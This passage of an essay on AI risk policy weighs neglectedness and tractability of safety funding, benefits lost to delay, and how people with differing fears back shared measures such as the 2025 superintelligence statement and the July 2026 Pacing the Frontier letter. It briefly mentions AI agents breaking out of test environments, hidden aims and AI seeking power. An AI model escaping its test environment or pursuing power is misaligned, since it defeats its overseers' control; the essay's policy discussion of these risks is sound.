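value of an extra dollar = value of solving the whole problem × share of it that 1% more funding would solve × percentage by which a dollar increases the funding.

The second factor measures tractability and the third measures neglectedness. If the world spends $100 million on a problem, an extra dollar increases the funding by 0.000001%. If it spends $10 billion, the increase is a hundred times smaller and the extra dollar is worth a hundred times less, but it can still be a good use of money if the problem is a hundred times more important. In the formula, a high score on one factor can offset a low score on another, unless the low score is zero. The critic instead treated neglectedness and tractability as tests that a cause must pass.

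Whether AI risk is neglected also depends on what the effort is compared with. Mathieu Lariviere of Meta, another signatory of the July letter, wrote that fewer than 10,000 people work full-time on reducing the risks of AI. He gave no source, but even if the true number is several times larger, it is small for an industry in which four companies invest over $200 billion in a quarter. A total for AI safety as a whole could also hide large differences between risks, since even a lot of research on hidden aims does very little to address gradual disempowerment.

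The objection about tractability is more serious for shared-premise arguments, because if nobody knows what advanced AI will be like, it is hard to know which research would help. The objection is weaker against mechanism arguments because people can try to prevent each step. The critic's claim that there is nothing to study has also become harder to defend, since developers now have agents that break out of test environments. Research on those agents may not apply to much more capable systems, but that possibility doesn't rule out all of the work. thezvi also quotes someone who used to think slowing down was pointless but, after seeing how much AI agents speed up the best alignment researchers, now thinks an extra six months might decide how things turn out.

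Part of this dispute is about whose money is being spent. One participant thought society should spend something on the risk of AGI arriving within ten years, but gave his own donations to animal welfare. A government that already pays for flood defences and vaccine research can reasonably fund work on AI risk too, even if a donor who wants the single best cause can choose another.

### The benefits of AI and other dangers

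Dynomight's reader said that everything carries some risk, so knowing that a risk is above zero does very little to settle what to do. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei counts lost benefits as a harm of not building AI.

To see how large the risk must be to justify a delay, suppose AI will save 10 million lives a year once it arrives, and a safety measure would delay it by a year. The delay would lose 10 million lives, or 0.125% of the 8 billion people alive. If we count only people alive now, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by more than 0.125 percentage points. A reader who puts the total risk at 5% should therefore accept the delay if it removes more than a fortieth of that risk, while a reader who puts it at 0.1% should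 refuse the delay even if it would remove the risk entirely.

The calculation doesn't apply to investigation, which need not delay anything, and it may make a slowdown look more harmful than it is. 80,000 Hours points out that if companies stopped building more powerful models, people could keep using today's and finding new uses for them. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for caution, while a good chance that AI would prevent some other catastrophe would favour speed.

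Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, because developers' choices change the probability. On this view, people have to decide how to build AI as well as whether to build it. That is a fair answer to anyone who treats the benefits as a reason to take no precautions, but it is less convincing as a reason to go ahead, since it depends on the precautions working. thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

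Some critics also object that talk of extinction raises investment in AI and distracts politicians from harm AI already does, such as misinformation, bias and invasions of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Distraction Argument and find its premises weak. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. More money could also pay for work on both present and catastrophic harms. But legislators have limited time, so the objection is stronger against a measure that helps only with a remote danger than against one like incident reporting, which would also help with present harms.

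### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

Judges who disagree about what is right still have to decide cases together. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, says they do this through **incompletely theorised agreements**, in which people accept a result and a modest reason for it without agreeing on any deeper theory. For example, three people can vote for the same law protecting an endangered species, one because people have duties to nature, another because the species keeps an ecosystem stable, and a third because it might provide a medicine.

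If such agreements are possible for AI, people who fear different mechanisms could back the same measure. It is encouraging that the focus groups supported policies such as incident reporting whether or not they worried about catastrophe. But people's reasons can matter again when somebody has to write the details. For example, a frozen tissue sample might be enough for the person who wants medicines, but it would not help the ecosystem.

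Sunstein also describes agreements on a general principle that leave particular cases open. People agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion, and legislators who require "a margin of safety" leave officials to decide how large it should be. Three public statements about AI are mostly agreements of this sort.

| Statement | What the signatories wanted | Who signed | What they left open |
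|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk (2023) | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. | Heads of AI companies, academics, politicians and philanthropists | Every choice of measure |
| Statement on superintelligence (October 2025) | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, and strong public support | Researchers and public figures, including political opponents | Who would judge the consensus and enforce the ban |
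| *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies | Which tools, and when to use them |

The 2023 statement doesn't specify how AI would cause harm or what measures to take, and its signatories later disagreed about what to do. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton signed both the statement and the 2025 call for a ban. Amodei also signed the statement, but according to Common Dreams he considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

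The 2025 statement calls for a specific measure, a ban on superintelligence, but still describes no mechanism. Its signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama, so people with very different politics can agree on a ban. The organisers' own polling found 64% support for waiting and only 5% for the status quo. However, supporters disagree about how long a ban should last. The statement would allow superintelligence once both conditions were met, while Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders, proposes to outlaw it permanently.

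*Pacing the Frontier* does not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many of the signatories he had talked to wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, but didn't want a pause. When akrolsmir copied the letter, it had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. According to a rough count that thezvi quotes, the signatories were 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

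Their reasons varied. Leo Gao of OpenAI feared that AI would improve itself in a runaway chain reaction. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic mentioned jobs, democratic institutions and the environment, and wanted binding rules immediately. Her colleague Jeremy Hadfield did not think the current pace was dangerous. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead, and Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing AI without proper care could do more harm than good.

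thezvi thinks the letter was right to be as ambiguous as possible about "emerging risks", because people could then sign it without endorsing a particular view of those risks. Soares complained that a reader might take the phrase to mean AI models breaking out of test environments when a signatory meant machines replacing humanity. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, says that people in legal disputes who disagree on an abstraction move to something more particular. The letter's drafters moved to something more abstract, which won them signatures but postponed the disagreement.

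Some agreement remained when it came to choosing measures. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the access of an employee, and both Anthropic and OpenAI committed to this. The proposal fits Sunstein's account well, since people can support it whether they fear power-seeking, misuse or careless companies. But ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown, even though Meta's chief scientist had signed the July letter.

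By 30 November, the companies' leaders were making different proposals, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Amodei wanted risk assessments, audits and a waiting period. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted shared limits on how far AI's intelligence could exceed that of humans. Demis Hassabis endorsed a global pact to keep humans in control. David Sacks, who advises the US president, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies could afford to follow the rules but start-ups couldn't. Congress had passed no new law by then. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) thought that could change when Democrats took control of Congress in January.

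Disagreement about the danger only partly explains why AI companies don't slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players who would all do better by cooperating but would each gain by breaking the agreement. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Companies in this position could agree completely about the mechanism behind the danger and still fail to slow down. Whichever argument had persuaded them, they would need a way to check on one another.

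Huamani and Chan report that Amodei thinks governments could most easily agree to ban obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thinks testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. The ban is also the narrowest of these measures. It targets a danger that every government already recognises, but it would do nothing to stop an AI from seeking power by other means.
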